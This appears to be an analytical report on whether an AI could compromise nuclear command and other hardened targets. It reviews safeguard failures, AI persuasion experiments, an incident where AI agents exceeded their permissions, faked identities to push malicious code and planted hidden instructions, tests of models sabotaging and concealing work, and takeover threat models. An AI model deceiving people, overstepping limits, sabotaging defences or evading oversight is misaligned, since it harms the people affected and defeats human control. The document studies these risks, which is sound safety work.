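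Pledges of human control are easier to find than descriptions of safeguards. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites a 2022 paper in which Britain, France and the United States told the United Nations they would keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a non-binding agreement that AI must not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired US general, adds that some other nuclear states separate nuclear and ordinary military systems even less clearly than the United States does.

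Outsiders can't learn from a pledge how many people must agree to a launch in North Korea, or whether the weapons there have locks. The American evidence therefore covers only one of the nine nuclear-armed states. An attacker who could use any state's weapons would look for the state with the weakest safeguards, which is probably not the United States, since it publishes its inquiries.

### The flight from Minot

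In August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew the warheads were there. According to the official findings in the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the plan was to move twelve missiles without nuclear warheads, six under each wing. Staff at Minot changed which missiles would go but didn't update the working documents that crews used. One of the two sets of six listed in those documents still had its warheads.

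The crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked the missiles before take-off, but all four checks failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the aircrew inspected only the set that really was harmless. The missiles then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

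Four independent checks, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail about once in 10,000 flights, so a common cause is a better explanation. The board suggests that the crews may have skipped steps because they believed no nuclear weapons were involved, which is the kind of shared belief that makes several approvers fail together. But the board also found that other crews were confused about the rules, and that some didn't think "verify" meant physically looking.

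Practice had drifted far from procedure. Crews should have spent 45 minutes checking the storage building before any other work began, but convoy crews had started hitching up the trailer while the check was still under way. Staff used to mark harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but had replaced these with a sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring signed handovers with serial numbers for bomber weapons, though it kept them for the warheads of land-based missiles. Inspectors had missed these changes, and the Pentagon had done little about a decade of reports that its attention to nuclear weapons was declining.

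The safeguards that failed were the ones for tracking and protecting the weapons. The Hudson Institute notes that the missiles stayed in US military custody throughout, but that from the morning of 29 August until the following afternoon they lacked the special protection nuclear weapons usually get. The last check, at Barksdale, worked. The incident didn't test the safeguards against launch, because nobody tried to use the missiles.

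### The intruders at Y-12

In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, the site in Tennessee that stores most of the US stock of highly enriched uranium. A guard took about 20 minutes to come and investigate, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) explains how the three protesters were able to cut through three fences and reach the outer wall of the uranium building. Alarms went off, but one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and another failed to notice the intruders on his camera. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. When the protesters hammered on the wall, officers took them for maintenance workers, who they said often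 turned up at night without warning.

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, and officials had considered it one of the better sites. The quarterly reports behind its high ratings drew on the contractors' self-assessments. A federal review two months earlier had found that its systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The systems did detect these intruders, but the guards were used to false alarms.

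The building's walls held, but the protesters came to make a point and didn't test them as thieves would have. Y-12 has no part in launching weapons, so the case is evidence about the theft of nuclear material. It still gives premise 2 some support, because the guards assumed an innocent explanation without anyone deceiving them, much as an office worker might assume that a stranger in overalls has come to fix the lift.

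### Cheating and screening among the crews

Missile crews are much closer to the launch. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency exam or known about the cheating and kept quiet. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use.

At Malmstrom, the exam failed as a safeguard, and so did the expectation that officers would report each other. The weapon locks and the rule requiring two officers in each crew stayed in place, and nobody has suggested that the officers who cheated tried to launch anything. An officer who shares test answers may be no more likely than anyone else to take part in an unauthorised launch. But the two-person rule works best when each officer would report the other, and many of these officers had got used to covering for colleagues.

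The Malmstrom and Minot missile wings had already failed nuclear safety and security inspections in 2008, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The contents of security tests can also leak. A few weeks after the Y-12 break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security test in a patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported.

Screening removes far more people than scandals do. In the later Cold War, the US services took several thousand of the roughly 100,000 people in the Personnel Reliability Program off nuclear duty each year, often for drug or alcohol abuse or psychological problems. Each removal means that monitoring caught someone unsuitable whom the first vetting had missed or who had changed since. The count doesn't show how many unsuitable people stayed. If the services removed 4,000 people in a year and that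 was four-fifths of those they should have removed, another 1,000 remained on duty. Any of them who wanted to launch a weapon would still have needed a partner and the codes.

### What a clean record can prove

These lapses show that individual safeguards fail, but the absence of any known unauthorised launch suggests that the system as a whole works. The more people have tried to cause such a launch, the stronger this evidence is.

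If each of *n* independent attempts has the same chance *s* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *s* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

**s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large**

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

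Nobody has published the number of serious attempts. An officer who talks about launching a missile and loses his post the next day probably leaves no public trace. If there have been 100 attempts, the lack of any known unauthorised launch is good evidence that the safeguards work. If there have been only ten, it is compatible with a success rate of one in four, and if there have been none, it puts no limit on the success rate.

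An unauthorised launch would be so hard to hide that outsiders can be fairly sure none has happened, but they can't tell whether this is due to strong safeguards or a lack of attempts.

Counting years avoids the need to know *n*, but it estimates something different, the yearly rate of unauthorised launches. None is known to have happened in the 81 years since 1945, which puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 3.6%, if the rate has been constant. This bound is too weak to be comforting, since a 3.6% yearly risk would mean about an 84% chance of at least one launch over 50 years. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the record alone. The bound also reflects past attackers, few of whom may have wanted to start a nuclear war.

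The design is the better evidence for a low success rate, because an unauthorised launch needs several things that different people hold. Knight-Boyle considers a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely for this reason. The Minot flight is a reason not to multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent. But the checks that failed there all relied on someone looking at the missiles, whereas a lock that needs a code won't open without it, whatever the crew believes.

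### A valid order given for false reasons

An attacker who deceived the president wouldn't need to defeat the locks and other safeguards against unauthorised use. If the president ordered a strike in the false belief that missiles were on their way, the codes would be genuine and crews following the rules would carry out the order. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that past reforms were aimed at rogue commanders and crew mistakes, while today's proposals concern an unwise first strike by the president.

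The president might have very little time to detect a deception. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

The main technical protection against false warning is a second source. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the US warning system uses two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. This is an AND-node made of machines, so deceiving staff at a radar station wouldn't produce a matching satellite signal. But the satellites detect a launch almost at once and the radars only about ten minutes later, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might act before the radars could confirm the warning.

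Independent sensors can also feed a shared computer. In November 1979 a training scenario got into live warning computers in Colorado, and displays showed a large Soviet attack. The sensors' independence did not prevent the false warning because the error entered after them, in the computers. Officers caught the mistake by contacting the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and none led to a launch. The public can partly count these warnings, unlike attempts at an unauthorised launch. If there were five serious ones, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a warning leads to a launch is still 45%. The warnings were also accidental, whereas an attacker could choose the worst moment and adapt the deception to the defenders' checks.

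Analysts disagree about how dangerous the short deadline is. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that US policy pushes a president towards launching, because missiles in silos may be lost if the president waits. The Congressional Research Service also reports the opposing view, that a president can wait for better information and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Missiles on submarines might survive to retaliate later. The second view is convincing in peacetime, when a surprise attack would seem strange, but less so during a war with a nuclear power. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents a false missile alert, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message. The military could confirm that it had detected nothing, but Knight-Boyle asks whether everyone would have assumed a mistake if the alert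 had come during a crisis.

A slower deception would work through the advice leaders receive. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use faked audio or video of leaders, or disinformation written by language models, to mislead those who make nuclear decisions. He also worries about unintended AI errors, since AI tools used in intelligence work could shape a leader's view of a crisis without the leader knowing.

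Premise 2 is more plausible here than anywhere else in nuclear command. Intelligence reports and analysis pass through many people and networks outside the nuclear system, and some of these are much more like an ordinary office than a missile silo. But a false report has to get past more people than a false missile warning does, and they have more time to check it. General Robert Kehler, who once led US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, he would first ask what was going on. That protection depends on the advisers having better information than the president, and a long deception could mislead them too.

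### New equipment and human control

Much of the US command system is old, and Knight-Boyle describes the older equipment as largely invulnerable to cyberattack because it had no connection to the internet. The United States is now replacing it, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that running and modernising the system would cost $154 billion over ten years.

Hays expects digital equipment to make the system faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses, especially where new components connect to old ones. Malicious software or false signals could enter at those points, and the military will also have to secure its networks and supply chains in ways the analogue system didn't require. He thinks too many organisations share responsibility for the work. He doesn't estimate the probability of a compromise. Modernisation may well be necessary, since the current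 architecture dates from the 1960s and the equipment is wearing out. But software needs suppliers and regular updates, so more people outside the launch crews will be able to make a serious mistake. That makes the system somewhat more like the companies in Verizon's data.

Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well the command system would resist cyberattack, and in 2021 it ordered an independent review of the risk of unauthorised or inadvertent use.

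US policy on AI was less specific as of January 2026. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A policy statement in the defence act for 2025 adds that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry it out. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, said his command would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep those decisions under human authority.

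These commitments deal mainly with machines that launch weapons by themselves. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, and considers that danger fairly easy to prohibit. Keeping a human in the loop protects less against deception, because an attacker would try to deceive that human.

Better communication between governments could help with false warnings, since a leader who sees an apparent attack could check it against announced tests or ask the other side. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* reports that the United States has proposed launch notifications and a crisis communication arrangement among the five recognised nuclear powers. As of May 2026, the five had not agreed to either.

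## Whether an AI attacker would beat the human record

Nearly all the attackers in the record were people, mostly criminals or intelligence officers. Premise 3 is that an AI would do at least as well, but some of the differences between an AI and an intelligence service would put the AI at a disadvantage.

### How an AI differs from an intelligence service

The table gives a judgement of whether each difference would help or hinder an AI attacker that works through messages, calls and online accounts and has no government backing.

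| Difference | Attempts | Success per attempt | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies working in parallel | Far more | Little change | Higher for the whole campaign |
| Patience | Little change | Higher where trust takes months | Lower for each approach |
| Low cost per conversation | More | Higher, with more effort per person | Little change |
| No fear of arrest | More | Little change | Higher, if it makes the AI less careful |
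| Knowledge of the target | Little change | Higher from public data, lower without inside sources | Lower if it approaches fewer unsuitable people |
| No physical presence | Fewer kinds | Lower | Lower, with nobody to follow or arrest |
| Money | Depends on its funds | Lower if it can't pay | Higher, because payments leave traces |
| Protection and belonging | Little change | Lower | Little change |

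An AI attacker's clearest advantage is the number of people it could approach. A human officer can cultivate only a few people at a time, while an AI with enough computing power could talk to every clearance holder it could find online. It also can't go to prison, though its developer might shut it down if someone exposed the campaign.

Intelligence services still seem to need people on the ground. ABC Color's *EE.UU. condena a dos años de cárcel a estadounidense* (2026) describes Thomas Pauken, an American living in China who worked for China's Ministry of State Security. He met possible sources in the United States and gave them phones and laptops for contacting his handler. He received at least $100,000 plus travel costs, and was later sentenced to two years in prison. Yeni Safak's *US sentences Chinese nationals to prison for military spying* reports 30-month sentences for two men who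 tried to recruit US service members and helped arrange hidden cash payments. If online contact were enough, the ministry would have less reason to expose its agents to arrest.

An AI could hire someone like Pauken, perhaps without revealing that it was an AI. But every go-between is another person the police can arrest and question, so the AI would lose some of the advantage of having nobody to catch.

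A government can also offer a spy an escape route and somewhere to live afterwards. An AI could only promise these things or pose as a government. A false promise may be enough at first, since Hoffman and Laatsch both dealt with FBI agents posing as foreign buyers.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than humans comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

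In three of the experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

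In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and longer replies. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to roughly human speed and length, and it did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. An AI posing as a human recruiter would need similar limits to seem human. For covert recruitment, then, it is fairer to conclude that the AI matched these debaters. That is still a serious ability, because an AI can hold thousands of conversations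 at once.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conversations about the charity had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Fading matters most when an attacker needs a recruit to keep passing secrets, since someone can leak a single file before the effect wears off. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

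Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and nobody could lose more than £1 to the charity, whereas a cleared analyst risks years in prison for handing over secrets and has a duty to report anyone who asks for them. The participants had also volunteered to have these conversations. The experiments measured average effects, but a recruiter needs a few unusual people. An AI that moves average opinion by 13 points could have a large effect or no effect on someone already close to betrayal.

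If the threefold advantage in fundraising carried over, an approach that works once in 1,000 tries for a human recruiter would work three times in 1,000 for an AI. The relative increase would be larger under a multi-person rule. If each person's chance of giving in rose from 5% to 15%, the chance of winning over three independent people would rise 27-fold, from 0.0125% to about 0.34%.

The experiments may tell us more about deception than about recruitment. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was false (a correlation of 0.05). The threat of prison protects less against deception than against recruitment, because someone who is duped into helping an attacker doesn't know that a crime is involved.

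### The maintainer who refused

An AI has already tried to deceive real people without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which AI agents attempted a hacking exercise. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

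In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduces the part of the technical report that describes another user publicly warning that the code was malicious.

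The test conditions made this behaviour easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI couldn't establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

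The incident is better evidence about attempts than about success. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs apparently included at least one unauthorised action, but later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so this isn't a reliable rate. The incident does show that an AI may turn to social engineering because it helps with a task, without a human attacker directing it.

One refusal is compatible with any success rate up to 95%, by the same calculation that applies to failed launch attempts. The agent also asked for approval of a code change, which is part of a maintainer's ordinary work, so we can't infer from this case how a vetted officer would respond to a request to commit espionage. AISI thought several cases were close calls, because alert people had stopped the agents where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

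### Recruiting strangers online

The closest parallel to what an AI could do remotely is human spies recruiting people through networking and job sites. In November 2025, MI5 warned British lawmakers about Chinese recruiters using LinkedIn "at scale" (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*).

In 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a broader warning, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. It accuses Chinese military intelligence of advertising for defence and foreign-policy analysts through fake consultancies, then paying recruits from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report. CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used* (2026) adds that former officials and soldiers are also targets. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using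 job sites to recruit insiders* reports that there have been thousands of these adverts and that China's foreign ministry called the accusation a fabrication.

Many of the people who answer them have no direct access to classified information. The bulletin also mentions prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked clearances, but gives no numbers. It shows many attempts and some successes, but provides no way to calculate a success rate.

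Some of these attempts may already involve AI. The Washington Post's *U.S. and allies say China is using job platforms* reports that officials are concerned China is using AI to flood networking sites with fake profiles and job offers. If so, human spies are already using AI, and future figures on online recruitment will reflect both.

Recent court cases show that a stranger on the internet can reach people inside hardened targets. David Slater, a retired army officer with a Top Secret clearance, worked for US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear deterrence. AFOSI's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak* reports that he sent classified information through a foreign dating site between February and April 2022. AFP (2025) reports that his contact claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

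Of these examples, Slater's case best supports premise 3, since an AI could have written messages under a similar false identity. But the secrets he passed concerned the war in Ukraine and gave his contact no control over nuclear weapons.

Korbein Schultz, an army intelligence analyst, first came into contact with his buyer through a freelance work site soon after he got his Top Secret clearance. The Justice Department says he provided dozens of sensitive military documents for about $42,000, despite clear signs that the buyer had links to the Chinese government. He received an 84-month sentence in 2025, according to MCAC's *Former U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Sentenced for Selling Sensitive Military Information*.

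Jinchao Wei, the sailor whom a Chinese officer first approached on social media, sold thousands of pages of ship manuals and other material for $12,000. AFP's *Former US Navy sailor sentenced to 16 years for selling secrets* (2026) reports that the officer first posed as a naval enthusiast. Wei carried on even though he had recently been trained to recognise foreign recruiters and had told a fellow sailor that the contact was "quite obviously" espionage (General, 2026, *Former US Navy sailor sentenced in San Diego for Chinese espionage*).

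Schultz and Wei both had strong reasons to suspect whom they were dealing with and accepted fairly small payments, so recruiting them didn't take a brilliant persuader. If most successful online recruitment works like this, an AI's main advantage would be finding more people who are willing to sell, rather than persuading loyal ones. That would still support premise 3, but more through the number of attempts than the success rate of each one.

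### More approaches also mean more reports

The extra attempts would also produce more warnings. Suppose that 0.1% of the cleared people an attacker approaches become recruits, 5% report the approach to a security officer, and the rest ignore it. An attacker who approaches 10,000 people should expect ten recruits and 500 reports. Ten times as many approaches would produce ten times as many of both.

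If the first report were enough to stop the whole campaign, the chance of getting a recruit before then would be:

**success rate / (success rate + reporting rate)**

This is 0.1 / 5.1, or about 2%, however many copies of the AI are working. The table shows how the result changes. Its middle columns assume that the reports don't stop the campaign.

| Success per approach | Reports per approach | Recruits from 10,000 approaches | Reports from 10,000 approaches | Chance of a recruit before the first report |
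|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 100 | 50 | 67% |

Making the AI ten times as persuasive therefore helps it as much as making people ten times less likely to report. Advertising may help a recruiter in both ways, because people who answer a job advert have already shown some interest and may see nothing to report. The Record reports that recruiters are moving from contacting people directly to letting applicants come to them, and this could be one reason why.

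One report would rarely stop a campaign run through thousands of unrelated identities, and many reports might overwhelm an office with few staff. A large campaign could still prompt a general warning, making everyone harder to approach.

The weak point is that people may not report at all. After Schultz pleaded guilty, the head of US Army counterintelligence said soldiers should report any request for sensitive information within 24 hours, according to the Justice Department. In Wei's case, the contact began in February 2022 and he told another sailor about it, but investigators did not begin looking into him until 2023, after finding unauthorised transfers of Navy information.

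### Whether past rates would still apply

Adjusting human success rates may be the wrong way to estimate how often a far more capable AI would succeed. An amateur chess player's results against other amateurs don't predict their results against a modern chess program, which would beat them every time. Similarly, the rate at which human spies recruit people with security clearances might not apply to an AI that could study one person for a year and adjust every message to that person's earlier responses.

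AI has also improved quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier systems couldn't match professional debaters in tests. In the new experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average effect when it could reply at full speed. A future system that could persuade almost anyone would get past most rules that require more than one person to agree.

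But unlike a chess player, who has to answer every move, an employee with a security clearance can stop replying, ask a colleague or report the conversation. Even a completely persuaded analyst can't supply codes that someone else holds, and a completely persuaded missile officer can't turn a second officer's key. The employee also has to consider their career, their family and the prospect of prison, and the AI can't remove these concerns by arguing well.

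These limits matter most when they don't depend on anyone's judgement. A skilled persuader could mislead someone about the risks or convince them to keep a conversation secret, much as Bishop disguised his relationship on official forms. Colleagues can't help if nobody tells them what is happening. Past rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a much more capable AI would persuade someone who keeps listening, but they may be a better guide to what one insider can give away, which depends more on the organisation's rules and equipment than on the attacker's skill.

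No experiment has yet shown that such a persuader exists, and the AI systems in Hackenburg's study lost their measured advantage at human speed. Premise 3 is most plausible for deceptive messages and for finding people willing to sell information, because current AI can already do much of that work on a large scale. The evidence is much weaker for recruitment that needs a meeting, a safe way to pay or a way out of the country.

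### When the AI is already inside

An AI would not need to persuade anyone to give it access if the organisation had already granted it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that governments should treat AI systems with such access as possible insiders. The memo's concern is misalignment, in which an AI's goals and actions differ from what its developers or users intended.

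US defence agencies now run AI models on classified networks. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users, and staff can create AI agents on it that can work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues say this use grew sharply in the six months before their memo.

Most insider-risk rules were not written with AI in mind, and many define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". Background checks look for debts or foreign ties, which an AI doesn't have, and a duty to report suspicious approaches doesn't help if nobody makes one.

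Pistillo and colleagues cite tests in which AI models disclosed information without permission, sabotaged work or tried to hide what they had done. They acknowledge that models may not behave this way in normal use, since the tests were designed to provoke it. The tests show that models can do these things but don't measure how often they would, so the results can't be compared with the rate of one known offender per 2.8 million clearance holders a year. A few months without a known case wouldn't establish a rate for AI either, especially if existing monitoring programmes aren't designed to detect such behaviour.

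The memo goes too far in calling the risks from AI and human insiders "functionally indistinguishable". An agency can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, which it can't do with a new employee. But copies of one model may all have the same weakness, unlike thousands of human employees, so they could fail together. If a model misused its access in one session in a million, and 1.3 million people each used it once a day, there would be an average of 1.3 cases a day.

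Isolation would still limit the damage, because a model on a closed network has no direct way to send secrets to the internet or coordinate with copies outside. But it might corrupt the analysis it produces or the systems it is allowed to change, so its permissions matter as much as the air gap.

An outsider could also try to deceive an AI that works inside an agency. In the AISI incident, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. An air gap reduces this risk by limiting what reaches the model, but an intelligence agency must analyse outside material, and some of it will come from adversaries.

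Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where an agency plans to use it, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the model escaped detection. They also want the government to define in advance what behaviour would make a model lose its access.

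## Which targets a takeover would need

An AI may not have to break into an agency, because it may already work inside one or be able to get what it needs from banks and software firms. Premise 4 rules out the second possibility, because it holds that a takeover would have to go through hardened targets and that the compromise the AI could achieve through the people there would be enough.

An AI may need to breach different targets depending on whether it is trying to kill everyone, wreck a civilisation or take power from governments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of the people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others mean something short of that.

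### Extinction as the test

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, examined the most demanding version of a takeover, one that causes human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study and co-wrote the RAND paper on safeguards, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team then tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate global heating.

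In its nuclear scenario, the RAND study considered governments putting AI into the decision chain, AI deceiving the people who decide, and AI gaining unauthorised control. It found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

That finding depends mainly on how much damage the weapons can do, not on launch safeguards. Vermeer expects survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agrees about present arsenals in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, but thinks a country could build one that might cause extinction if it really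 wanted to. The study is therefore little help in judging how hard it would be to get into nuclear command.

The team was less confident about the other two scenarios. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of diseases with nearly 100% lethality, so it couldn't rule this out. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. In the other scenario, a few hundred megatons of gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could heat the planet enough to make it uninhabitable. The team counted this scenario as a possible refutation of its hypothesis, although it was unclear what part AI would play.

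For either of these scenarios, an attacker would need laboratories or chemical plants, not launch codes, and most such facilities aren't hardened targets. RAND's team expected people to survive the scenario that requires breaching the most hardened targets. The study therefore gives premise 4 less support than its sceptical tone suggests.

RAND also lists four things an AI would need in any scenario: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The attempt fails if any one is missing. If each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all four would be below 1%. They are probably not independent, though, since an AI that is good at persuasion could persuade people to connect it to physical systems.

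Extinction may be the wrong test, because an AI that depends on people to run its power stations would shut itself down by killing them. It would have reason to take control first and keep them working.

### Control without extinction

This is close to the main objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on risks from AI. The Observatory argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. For example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI in control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

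The example makes conquest look easier than it is. Germany had already invaded with an army that could occupy the country, and the ratio leaves out everyone killed in the fighting before the bombing. A similar threat from an AI would work only if people believed that the AI could do more damage and that they couldn't stop it. Convincing them might require the military control that hardened targets protect.

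One reader of the Observatory's reply objected that RAND deliberately chose a narrow question, and that losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier. This is a fair defence of the study, but anyone who cites the study against the possibility of a takeover is using an answer to a different question. The Observatory is right that a takeover would need far fewer deaths, but that doesn't mean it would need less access.

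### Defences that an AI would have to defeat together

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, defends a version of premise 4 that doesn't depend on extinction. He was answering a scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them and kills nearly everyone within hours. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they were.

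In his reply on disease, he multiplies the effects of several modest improvements. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so dividing by 18 would reduce that to about one or less, and the outbreak would stop growing.

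Buterin says such defences help only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack every country's or city's defences at once, and it doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. On this view, an attacker faces many separate targets and has to defeat most of them together.

Buterin expects software security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers with good AI tools can find and remove bugs before release, leaving attackers fewer to exploit. He admits that most security specialists are less optimistic. He also wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices, are loyal to them and help them resist persuasion. Reaching everyone would be hard, but he thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and some company staff might be enough.

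He also thinks the defence doesn't have to be complete. An AI that already holds a powerful position has something to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure could deter it. Suppose it values its present position at 80, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at zero. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. Defences that cut that chance from 95% to 70% would prevent the attack, even though the AI would probably still have succeeded. This assumes that the AI weighs its prospects this way and doesn't expect its position to get worse if it waits.

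Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, but objects that in the scenario the only systems good enough to build the defences are the ones the defences are meant to stop. By then, nobody has learned to make advanced AI loyal, the leading companies have merged with or crushed their rivals, and political leaders already trust the AI. Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that those systems could fail to produce defences that would block them, or produce poor ones.

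Kokotajlo and Demski are in effect claiming that *b*, in the model used for approvers who fail together, is close to 100%, so a hundred cities with separate defences count as one target if the same AI designed all the defences.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, replied that such sabotage would be risky. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect sabotage and could train the AI against it. Kokotajlo expects the evidence to be too ambiguous for that. The AI could run plenty of visible defensive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered, and staff wouldn't agree on what the gaps meant.

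They also disagree about how close to the leader a rival has to be. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind the leader's would lose. Davidson answers that equipping buildings or armies takes years, so six months may make little difference. Lukas Finnveden worries that having several AI companies won't help if all their systems are misaligned, because the systems may cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Davidson thinks humans could offer one of the systems a deal to inform on the others, and that humans have working courts to make such promises credible. Finnveden doubts that humans would make the offer even if it would prevent a takeover.

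Buterin's argument is good when defenders have AI that the attacker didn't build and can't influence. He says defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether that will happen. What happens at a few AI companies will largely determine whether defenders have independent systems, so those companies matter more to a takeover than many military bases do.

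### What softer targets could provide

The case against premise 4 is that an attacker could gain power through organisations that few people think of as hardened. In the Cold Takes post, AIs earn money, recruit human allies and build their own weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people with the proceeds. It also expects AI to manipulate traditional and social media so that people might not resist. In Kokotajlo's version, officials and company leaders hand over authority because the AI seems trustworthy and useful.

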